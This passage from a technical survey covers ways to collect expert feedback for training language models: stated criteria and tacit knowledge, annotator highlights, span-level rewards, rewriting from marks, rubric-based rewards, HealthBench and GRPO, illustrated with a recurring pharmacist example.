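| I | 14.3 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
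| **Average** | **16.1** | **29.4** | **26.3** | **24.3** |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts and raised it for one. When the reasoning was added too, accuracy for seven experts was still lower than with the background-only version. Ordinary fine-tuning on an expert's scores, with no description of the expert, averaged 33.3 percent.

Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to *tacit knowledge*, the part of a judgment that experts can't put into words. The results for the six dimensions fit this explanation. Across experts and edits, the model matched 33 to 36 percent of scores for technical validity, market size and specificity, which the researchers think a reader can judge mainly from the proposal. It matched less than 10 percent for competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness, which call for outside knowledge or value judgments. However, a small model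 may lack the outside knowledge, in which case even a perfect statement of the expert's criteria wouldn't help it.

There are other reasons for caution besides the small model and the single editing method. Developers have mostly designed such methods to edit facts, and an edit may become less effective as its text gets longer, regardless of its content. The researchers could have tested this by giving the model another expert's criteria, but they report no such control. They also varied the written information only in the edits, so they did not test the more obvious use of criteria, putting them in a capable model's prompt. The sample is also small. If criteria made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would still occur about 7 percent of the time.

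Because the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, their standards may also have changed by then. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were the same, and the rest differed by one point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of cases, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. But if the 37.5 percent figure is roughly right, a model that matches 29 percent of an expert's scores is doing less badly than it seems.

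### Why stated reasons can be wrong

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Something can influence people's responses without their noticing. When asked for their reason, they give one that seems plausible, which may or may not be the true one. For example, a pharmacist who preferred an answer because it was shorter could sincerely cite the bleeding risk as the reason.

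Giving reasons can also change the judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who just rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Analyzing reasons, or evaluating every attribute of every course, again moved their choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think that analyzing reasons draws attention to criteria that aren't the best, while rating many attributes makes all the options seem more alike. The second effect could be a problem for any method that asks an expert to judge an output on a long list of axes.

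Neither study is direct evidence about domain experts, because the students were novices and the experts supplied the standard for a good judgment. A pharmacist who explains decisions to doctors every day has much more practice at giving reasons than a student has at explaining why they like a jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also acknowledge that a change of attitude after reflection isn't harmful in itself, since the new attitude may be better informed.

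Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was also controversial. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats their dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarized views on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended people's reports of their thoughts during a task but had less confidence in explanations given afterwards.

### Criteria that change during grading

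Experts can't give some of their reasons in a questionnaire because they haven't formed them yet. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants evaluated how well a model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants could change, and they then marked outputs as good or bad. The software chose automatic checks that agreed with each participant's marks.

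Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most entities. Another participant, deciding whether to let the model extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for this problem, in which people need to grade outputs to work out the criteria they need for grading.

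When a participant's criteria drift because they notice a new kind of error, they have learned something about their own objective, and the later criterion is better evidence of it. But if they relax "all" to "most" because the model rarely achieves "all", they may only be lowering the standard to fit the model. Training on the relaxed criterion would then teach the next model to repeat the current one's faults.

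The participants were working on an unfamiliar task the researchers had given them, so their criteria may have been less settled than those of a pharmacist with twenty years of practice. But the pharmacist would also be new to the particular ways a chatbot goes wrong.

### Better ways to ask

One remedy is to ask experts for their reasons at the moment of judgment, before they forget them or replace them with tidier ones. But thinking about reasons can alter the judgment, as it did for the students judging jam, so He and colleagues let people vote first and then used the replay to prompt their memory. Reasons collected this way improved predictions slightly, whereas those from Lin and colleagues' questionnaire mostly made them worse. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that timing caused the difference, and He and colleagues accept that some of the spoken explanations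 may also be rationalizations.

Another remedy is to ask about a concrete output. In Shankar and colleagues' study, the two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful, and one of them discovered rules missing from the task's written instructions. A participant who had started with criteria said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. But concrete cases aren't enough by themselves. The last part of Lin and colleagues' questionnaire asked for reasons about specific proposals, and adding those reasons lowered average accuracy further.

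A developer can also check experts' stated reasons against their later choices. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address that ended in ".edu". For email addresses, predictions based on people's written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. The developer in the pharmacist example could set aside 20 pairs of answers, predict the pharmacist's votes on them with and without the stated criteria, and use the criteria only if they improve the predictions.

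When an expert's stated rule conflicts with a later choice, either one may be the mistake. The email rule was probably an oversight, but a pharmacist who votes late in the afternoon for an answer without a bleeding warning may just be tired. The developer can show the pharmacist the rule and the choice and ask which to keep. This takes little time because the developer only has to ask when the two conflict.

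### Whose objective the model learns

Experts might have different objectives, even if each could state their own perfectly. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model shouldn't extract "#Nike" at all, and the other meant that it should extract "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades.

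Developers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. In He and colleagues' data, this would overrule 20 percent of individual annotators' harmlessness judgments and 23 percent of their helpfulness judgments. Predictions based on a person's own examples matched about 36 percent of these dissenting judgments, while predicting the majority vote would by definition match none.

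Lin and colleagues argue that experts can apply different standards that are all reasonable, and that a system should represent the range of expert views instead of a single score. Collecting enough data on each expert to do this is expensive. The alternative is to choose whose standards to use, and a developer who doesn't choose deliberately will still end up favoring some experts' standards. Before any editing, Lin and colleagues' model matched 34 percent of expert A's scores and 2 percent of expert C's, so an unadjusted model would have served A far better than C.

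Even imperfect reasons help a developer tell a mistake from a difference in priorities. Suppose a second pharmacist votes for answer A. If the pharmacist's comment is "I didn't notice that the patient takes warfarin", the developer can discard the vote. If it is "B gives the warning but leaves the patient with nothing to take for the pain", the two pharmacists want different things from the chatbot, and more votes won't settle which pharmacist it should follow.

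## Marking the passages that matter

The annotators in He and colleagues' study took about five minutes per pair to explain their votes aloud. Highlighting a passage should take less effort, because the person only has to point at words already on the screen. Researchers tried this long before chatbots. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked people to label movie reviews as positive or negative and to highlight the phrases that justified the label. They called these highlights *rationales*.

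### Highlights as evidence for a label

A label such as "negative" applies to a whole review, so a learner needs many labeled reviews to work out which words earned it. A highlight on "the movie is so badly put together" narrows the search. For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. A classifier that judges reviews as the annotator does should be less sure about the copy, because some of the evidence is gone. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which here gave every word in the vocabulary a weight and added up the weights of the words in a review. For a positive review x and a shortened copy v, training added the requirement

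$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

where w is the list of weights and μ is the smallest acceptable drop in the score. For a negative review, deleting the phrase must raise the score instead. Training can break the requirement at a cost, so one careless highlight does little harm.

One of the researchers highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases in each of 1,800 reviews. When the classifier learned from 1,600 of these reviews, the highlights raised its accuracy on new reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, removing about a third of the errors. With highlights on only half of the reviews, accuracy was still 91.7 percent.

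Highlighting takes longer than labeling alone, though. Of the four annotators timed, three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long when they also highlighted, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. A developer could use that extra time to label about twice as many reviews. Training on 1,600 reviews without highlights gave an accuracy of 88.5 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for 800 reviews with highlights on half of them. That difference is tiny for a test set of 200 reviews, but highlighting was at least as good a use of the time.

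People also highlight in different ways. One annotator marked about five phrases per review and another more than eleven. Two annotators even highlighted parts of the same four phrases in support of opposite verdicts. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore treated highlights as noisy evidence of a person's standards, much as Jeon and colleagues treat choices. Their method looks for the classifier weights θ and annotator habits φ that best explain both the labels y and the highlights r:

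$$\prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\; p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The habits include how reliably the person marks words that support the label and how long their highlights tend to be. If someone highlights a whole clause of praise, the second factor can attribute the "of" and "the" inside it to habit, so the classifier doesn't learn to treat those words as praise. This method used the highlights more effectively than deleting phrases did, and it improved accuracy for every annotator.

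A later result makes the human effort look less necessary. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that highlights generated by a program helped as much as human ones. Praise and criticism in a movie review are obvious to anyone who reads English, so a program could plausibly find them. Highlights should be more useful when they depend on knowledge that the developer's tools lack.

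### Correcting what a classifier relies on

In Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues' *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), a plant biologist had such knowledge. The researchers trained a neural network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light than ordinary photographs. The network was right 99 percent of the time, which seemed too good for such a difficult task.

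The researchers then made heatmaps of the image regions that most affected each decision. For infected leaves, the network relied on the agar, the nutrient gel on which the leaf samples lay, even when disease spots were visible on the leaf. The gel under infected leaves reflected light differently from the gel under healthy ones. More labels from the same experiment wouldn't have corrected this, because the labels were right and the gel predicted them very well.

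The biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis and supplied masks that separated the leaf from everything else. Leaving out class weights and a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the new training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{d} \left( A_d \, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_d} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the second, h is the activity in the network's last image-processing layer at position d, and ŷ is the probability the network gives to class k. A is 1 at positions the biologist ruled out and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the prediction would change if the activity at that position changed slightly, so training penalizes any influence from the ruled-out positions. λ sets the strength of this second penalty.

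After this training, the network relied only on the leaf, and for infected samples often on the disease spots it had previously ignored. Its accuracy on the original images fell from 99 to 95 percent, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the correction. Schramowski and colleagues then replaced the background of the test images with an average value, which removed the clue in the gel. On these images, the correction raised accuracy from 81 to 87 percent when the average came from the background regions of the training images, and from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 82 percent when it came from the whole images.

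This is good evidence that one piece of expert knowledge can fix a fault that labels cannot, but the experiment was simple. The biologist's rule was the same for every image, and the researchers simulated the exchange between expert and model. The correction worked only partly on ordinary color images, where the network continued to use the background. Schramowski and colleagues add that scientific experts don't always know the reasons for a prediction. In the early stages of the disease, for example, even an expert can't be certain which part of a leaf should matter. The expert can still safely rule out the gel, but might be wrong to mark one part of the leaf.

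### A separate reward for each span

A chatbot's answer is an output, so marks on it have to change what the model writes. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) turned such marks into rewards for parts of an answer. A small language model answered questions using Wikipedia passages. Fifteen crowdworkers, chosen through a qualification test, marked spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and spans that were false or unsupported by the passages.

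When an answer left out information, the workers highlighted it in the source passages. The pharmacist could do the same for answer A by marking the bleeding warning in a drug leaflet.

The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model judges every part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, and the factual model judges every sentence. Each gives +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The completeness model gives the whole answer one score. The reward after word t is

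$$r_t = \sum_{k} w_k R_k - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where the sum includes only the reward models whose segment ends at that word. The second part is the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The weights w were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. If answer A included the sentence "Ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin", the sentence would earn 0.3 for being relevant and lose 0.5 for being false, for a total of −0.2. A true and relevant sentence would earn 0.8. Ordinary RLHF would give one number after the last word, and training would have to find out which sentence was responsible.

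Human evaluators compared the resulting model with one trained on votes from the same workers, using 200 test questions. The model trained on marks made fewer errors of both kinds. Its answers were more complete in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent. Overall preferences were much closer, with evaluators favoring the model trained on marks in 30.5 percent of cases and the model trained on votes in 24.5 percent, and ties in the rest. If evaluators had no real preference, a gap at least this large would still appear nearly 30 percent of the time. The baseline was also weak, since the vote-based reward model predicted held-out votes correctly only 57.2 percent of the time.

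Some of the benefit of span rewards comes from attaching each reward to a specific part of the text, whether a person or a classifier judges it. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 using an existing toxicity classifier instead of human annotations. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.130 when the classifier scored only the finished text and 0.081 when it scored the change in toxicity after each sentence.

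With separate rewards, the developer must also decide how much each kind of error matters. Without the relevance reward, the model over-optimized for completeness. Its answers became 76 percent longer because it copied large parts of the passages, and the completeness reward nearly tripled. A pharmacist's marks would show that A has an omission and some padding, but not how much padding the pharmacist would tolerate to avoid an omission.

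Later work still trains on marked spans, but often uses a model instead of people to mark them. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes marking individual words by hand as too laborious for the amount of data developers now use, and lists methods in which a strong language model finds the good and bad spans. In *ROSS* (2026), a model selects the parts of a response that are fit to train on. Automatic checks then confirm that the selection matches the stored text, includes the complete answer and leaves out every error found in an audit.

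People still supply the marks in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which concerns coding agents. Its simpler method gives words in good and bad spans different weights while the model learns to imitate a transcript. This can weaken the imitation of bad spans but can't push the model away from them. The second method adapts KTO, a training method that learns from single outputs labeled good or bad instead of pairs. The reward of a span S is

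$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training compares this value with a running average over all spans, then pushes it above the average for good spans and below it for bad ones. However, each span is the agent's whole response to one user request, so the mark is closer to a thumbs up or down on each reply than to a highlighted sentence.

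### Rewriting what people disliked

A developer can also use a mark as an instruction to revise the text. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama answered each question twice. The procedure then had four steps:

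1. An annotator highlights the spans they like and dislike in both answers.
2. For each span, the annotator ticks reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", and can add a comment. The researchers had built the list (20 reasons for liking and 19 for disliking) from comments in a pilot study. The annotator then votes for the better answer.
3. Llama receives the question, the source document, one of its answers and all the feedback on that answer. It rewrites the answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right. It may change nearby text to keep the answer coherent, but an automatic check rejects sequences in which a step makes several separate edits.
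4. Each version and the next one form a preference pair, with the later version as the winner. The model trains on these pairs with a method similar to DPO.

Suppose the pharmacist marks answer A's advice to take one or two tablets as wrong and its paragraph on meals as unnecessary. The first rewrite corrects the advice, and the second also cuts the paragraph. Training then uses one pair of answers that differ mainly in safety and another pair that differ mainly in length, whereas the pharmacist's vote for B mixed the two differences.

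The data contained 277 answers with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked spans, and each disliked span gave one rewriting step. The highlights averaged about 80 words, closer to a paragraph than a phrase. Marking, giving reasons and voting took 455 seconds per pair of answers, against 419 seconds for voting alone. The extra 36 seconds covered about ten highlights and forty ticked reasons, which seems very quick. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is small because annotators already have to look for reasons when they compare two long answers. Wu and colleagues also report that marking and voting each took about six minutes, but their workers marked one answer in that time and compared four when voting.

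Four people then judged 263 pairs of answers from the competing models. The table gives the Elo ratings from their judgments, along with ratings from 2,898 comparisons by a GPT-4-based judge. Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The intervals are for each model's difference from the best model.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference | Elo, GPT-4-based judge |
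|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Votes | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewrite | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all 1,303 pairs | **1634** | – | **1629** |

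The best model's lead of 169 points over votes means that people would prefer its answer about 73 percent of the time. But the interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51 to 81 percent. Rewriting based on marks probably did beat votes, though by human judgment the advantage could be very small. The GPT-4-based judge put the lead between 207 and 291 points, which is more precise but measures the judge's preferences rather than people's.

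### What the marks contribute

Most of the improvement came from comparing an answer with a thoroughly revised version of itself. The model did almost as well with 277 adjacent pairs as with all 1,303, so the large number of pairs doesn't explain the gain. Isolating one fault at a time doesn't seem to explain it either, because pairing the original answer directly with the final rewrite gave a rating of 1612, and the difference from 1634 could be chance.

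That revision took extra computation, whereas the model trained on votes learned from pairs of first attempts. A second attempt might be clearly better than the first even if nobody had marked anything. CH-Wang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by having Llama rewrite its answers without marks, or with marks it made itself, but they report no unmarked rewriting and say they have not yet tried model-made marks. Automatic highlights worked as well as human ones on the movie reviews, which is a reason to expect that some of the gain would remain without human marks. The comparison therefore favors the whole procedure over votes but doesn't show how much the human marks added.

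The models also differed in smaller ways. Every model that learned from pairs of rewrites had first learned to imitate the final rewrites, while the model trained on votes had not. Imitation alone had no visible benefit, but it may have prepared the model for the next stage. The researchers also chose the best training loss for each kind of pair. They used DPO for votes and a variant of it for rewrites, because DPO could make the model break down completely when trained on nearly identical versions.

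CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators rarely marked the same things. When all four worked on the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on votes (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so an annotator might well accept a mark that another had made. Other studies found more agreement with looser measures. Wu and colleagues' workers also disagreed about exact boundaries, but they agreed on relevance for 83 percent of sentence parts and on factual errors for 92 percent of sentences. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, 76 to 91 percent of each annotator's highlights overlapped with someone else's. CH-Wang and colleagues don't report a comparable figure, so it is unclear whether their annotators noticed different faults or wanted different things. A developer could find out by showing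 each pharmacist the other's marks and asking which they accept.

The study also doesn't describe its annotators as domain experts. Most of the reasons on the list concern usefulness, sourcing and style, which an attentive lay reader can judge, and the researchers expect that advice or tutoring would need a different list. An expert's marks might add more, because experts could identify faults that the model and a lay reader would both miss, but the model would still have to correct them. If the pharmacist only ticks "factually wrong" beside the advice on tablets, a small model that has learned little about warfarin may replace one error with another. The pharmacist would then have to write the correction, which would take much longer than highlighting.

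It is also unclear whether the method would improve much larger models, as CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger model should make better repairs, but it would probably also make fewer mistakes that a lay annotator could find, in which case the choice of annotator would matter more.

### Marked regions in images

People can mark faults in images in a similar way. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected marks on 18,000 generated images. Annotators clicked on places where something looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, or where the image didn't match the prompt. Each click covered a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. The annotators also marked words in the prompt that were missing from the image or shown incorrectly, and gave each image four scores, including one for plausibility. Three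 people annotated each image, and the researchers averaged their clicks into a heatmap.

A model trained on this data learned to predict the marks on new images. Its heatmaps of implausible regions matched the human ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation was only 0.21 for mismatches with the prompt. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to missing objects, because it is unclear where an annotator should click when something isn't in the image. The pharmacist has the same difficulty with answer A. Marking the neglected word in the prompt avoids this problem, as does marking the missing sentence in a source passage, but the model found only about a third of the neglected words.

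The researchers used the predicted heatmaps to repair images. They turned the heatmaps into masks, had an image generator called Muse redraw only the masked regions, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They give examples of better images but no success rate.

They also improved Muse itself. It produced eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and the researchers trained it further on the best image for each prompt if its predicted score was high enough. In a blind comparison of plausibility on 100 new prompts, six people preferred the new version in 52 percent of cases and the old one in 17 percent. This training used the predicted scores, not the marked regions, so it is evidence that a model of human judgments can improve an image generator, but it doesn't show that the marks helped training more than scores alone would have. The researchers leave training on the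 heatmaps to future work.

More detailed feedback can make a reward model worse. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned directly from these ratings. Others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as brightness or whether the image showed the right objects, and then combined them into an overall score. These models predicted people's ratings of new images less accurately than the first. When people compared the top-ranked images from the two kinds of model, they preferred each kind about a quarter of the time and were unsure about half the time.

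AI models scored the separate qualities, so the scores may not have matched what people saw. The experiment also used no marked regions, and its reward model could only add up the qualities with fixed weights. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against having experts mark passages.

A second experiment helps explain the failure. Collins and colleagues invented a rule for labeling images good or bad based on whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned these three qualities did better than one that learned only the final label. Adding other qualities helped very little, and replacing the three with irrelevant ones made the predictions much worse.

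Detail helped only when it concerned the qualities that decided the verdict, and in real use the developer often doesn't know which qualities those are. Irrelevant questions also take up people's time. Annotators took nearly 13 seconds on average to judge which of two images was funnier, and they were unsure in 98.6 percent of cases. A developer who gives pharmacists a fixed list of faults to mark could also end up asking about irrelevant ones, and could reduce that risk by first asking the pharmacists what belongs on the list.

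## Turning experts' key points into scoring criteria

Once a pharmacist has stated a key point as a criterion, a language model can use it to check every answer the policy writes during training. Developers call this model a *judge*. It reads the question, the answer and the criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

### Writing a criterion that a model can check

The obvious wording for a criterion is often too loose. For example, an answer could meet the criterion "mentions bleeding" by saying that ibuprofen causes none. "States that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding" is safer. It also gives the judge the fact to look for, so grading doesn't require knowledge of pharmacology.

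*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data, write criteria for training. The expert first reads several answers and restates in their own words what the user wants. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing a Spanish economics article. A criterion based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary, which this user doesn't need.

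The expert then tests each criterion on the judge. They grade an answer by hand, compare their verdict with the judge's, and reword the criterion if its wording caused a disagreement. Next they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion for a poem was "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The author fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonants.

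Criteria can also be too small. If the pharmacist split the warning into "mentions warfarin", "mentions ibuprofen" and "mentions bleeding", a sentence denying the risk would earn full marks. Mehta and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest unit that still means something.

### From criteria to a reward

The usual reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

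Here w is the weight of criterion j, and c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pharmacist writes three criteria for the ibuprofen question.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Names a safer painkiller | 3 | Not met | Not met |
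| Uses language a patient can follow | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.2** | **0.7** |

Answer B earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Training then works as in RLHF, with this number in place of the reward model's score. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), technical reports suggest that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or preparing data.

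When criterion scores are added up, meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. An answer that gives only the warning earns 0.5, and so does one that omits the warning but names a safer painkiller in plain language. The pharmacist would be unlikely to consider these answers equally good.

The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways on medical and science questions and got better results overall with the single rating. A judge given all the criteria together can give a low rating to any answer that omits the warning, however good the rest is. But the developer can no longer see which criteria lowered an answer's rating, or be sure that the judge applies the pharmacist's weights.

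### Who writes the rubric

A rubric reflects expert feedback only if experts shaped it. Experts can write the criteria themselves, or grade examples and give explanations from which a model can derive the criteria. Many rubrics that developers use in training come from a model alone.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model extract research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, then trained another model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts approved 84 percent of the rubric items and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 percent of the goals. Models can evidently write useful criteria when given a good paper. But the experts only evaluated the rubrics and plans, so the experiment isn't evidence about training on expert feedback.

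Gunjal and colleagues directly compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones. They trained on about 3,500 health conversations and tested on another 1,000 using physician-written criteria. All three rubric methods in the table used the single overall rating.

| Training signal | Test score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| A model's 1–10 rating | 23.9 |
| A model's 1–10 rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
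| Rubric by a model | 32.0 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric by a model that had seen a reference answer | **35.9** |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from a reference answer, even though physicians had also written the test criteria. The 1.1-point difference could be chance. Without a reference answer, the model's rubrics were about 3 points worse than the physicians'. Reference answers can contain expert knowledge, and here they seem to have conveyed about as much of it as the physicians' rubrics did.

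Other evidence favors human-written rubrics more strongly. Mehta and colleagues cite RubricBench, a test in which a judge was about 27 points more accurate with them than with model-written ones. But the test measured the judge's verdicts, and a better judge doesn't always produce a policy that is better by the same amount.

### HealthBench

The physicians' rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment came from HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Answers earn points for good content and lose them for harmful or unhelpful content. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether an answer gives a clear referral in an emergency, apply to many.

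GPT-4.1 judges whether answers meet the criteria. To validate it, OpenAI had physicians grade model answers against the consensus criteria. The resulting file holds 60,896 grades of 29,511 answers, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The measure of agreement is macro-F1, which averages the judge's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore agree with them that often, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians.

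That standard is not very high, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, and in 30 percent when the criterion was about asking the user for more context. The validation also leaves out the criteria for single conversations, which make up most of the test. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench's point values because physicians set them without a stated rationale or a formal link to medical evidence, so two physicians might weight the same omission very differently.

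HealthBench is still in use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* cites it among the company's health tests, along with a newer version, HealthBench Professional. On an aggregate of such tests, GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's frontier models of the time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), small open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 26 and 31 percent on HealthBench before further training, and at most 40 percent after it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, so these scores aren't comparable with those given by GPT-4.1.

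### Why partial credit helps a model learn

Most rubric training uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose four answers to the ibuprofen question earn 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.21, so the values of A are about 1.4, 0.5, −0.9 and −0.9. The policy learns to prefer the two answers with the warning. If the reward were instead 1 for an answer that meets all three criteria and 0 for any other, all four answers would earn 0, and with no difference between them the policy would learn nothing.

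If the policy succeeds with probability p and writes G answers, a pass-or-fail reward wastes the group with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 43 percent. The waste is greatest on questions the policy nearly always fails or nearly always gets right.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used this argument to make a small amount of expert time go further. They work at the investment company Vanguard, and their policy rewrites a user's question as a search query. Their method has four steps:

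1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten queries as 0, 1 or 2 and explain each grade.
2. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), naming the key entities (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. They check that a judge using the rubric ranks queries as the experts did.
4. They train the policy on a weighted average of the rubric score and an automatic score for how high the search ranks passages containing the answer.

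The table shows the share of groups in which the rewards differed and how often a passage containing the answer appeared in the top three results.

| Reward | Groups with differing rewards (%) | Answer in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9 |
| Pass or fail | 6.5 | 68.0 |
| Graded search score | 41.4 | 71.9 |
| Graded search score and expert rubric | **44.6** | **74.0** |

The full method beat the pass-or-fail reward by 6 points, but the experts account for only part of that gain. The automatic search score had already raised the share of useful groups to 41.4 percent, and the rubric raised it by about 3 more points. The rubric improved search results by 2.1 points, which equals the full method's entire advantage over leaving the question unchanged. The pass-or-fail run was also at a disadvantage because the researchers replaced wasted groups with new ones only in the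 other runs.

Differing rewards also don't guarantee a better policy. The graded search score gave the policy many more useful groups, yet the trained policy did no better than skipping the rewriting. GRPO can even magnify a judge's mistakes. If four answers all deserve 0.5 and the judge wrongly gives one 0.7, that answer gets an A of 1.7, more than the best answer got in the example above.

Bansal and colleagues produced a useful rubric from 100 graded examples, which is encouraging for an expert with one free afternoon. However, the test used general-knowledge questions, which call for little financial expertise. The researchers also didn't try a rubric written by a model alone, and a model could easily have suggested the criterion "keep the user's intent".

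### Results with expert-written criteria

Experts wrote all of Mehta and colleagues' criteria. Their ComplexConstraints collection has 1,000 training prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar office work, with 10 to 40 criteria each. One expert wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of the prompts, using the share of criteria met as the reward.

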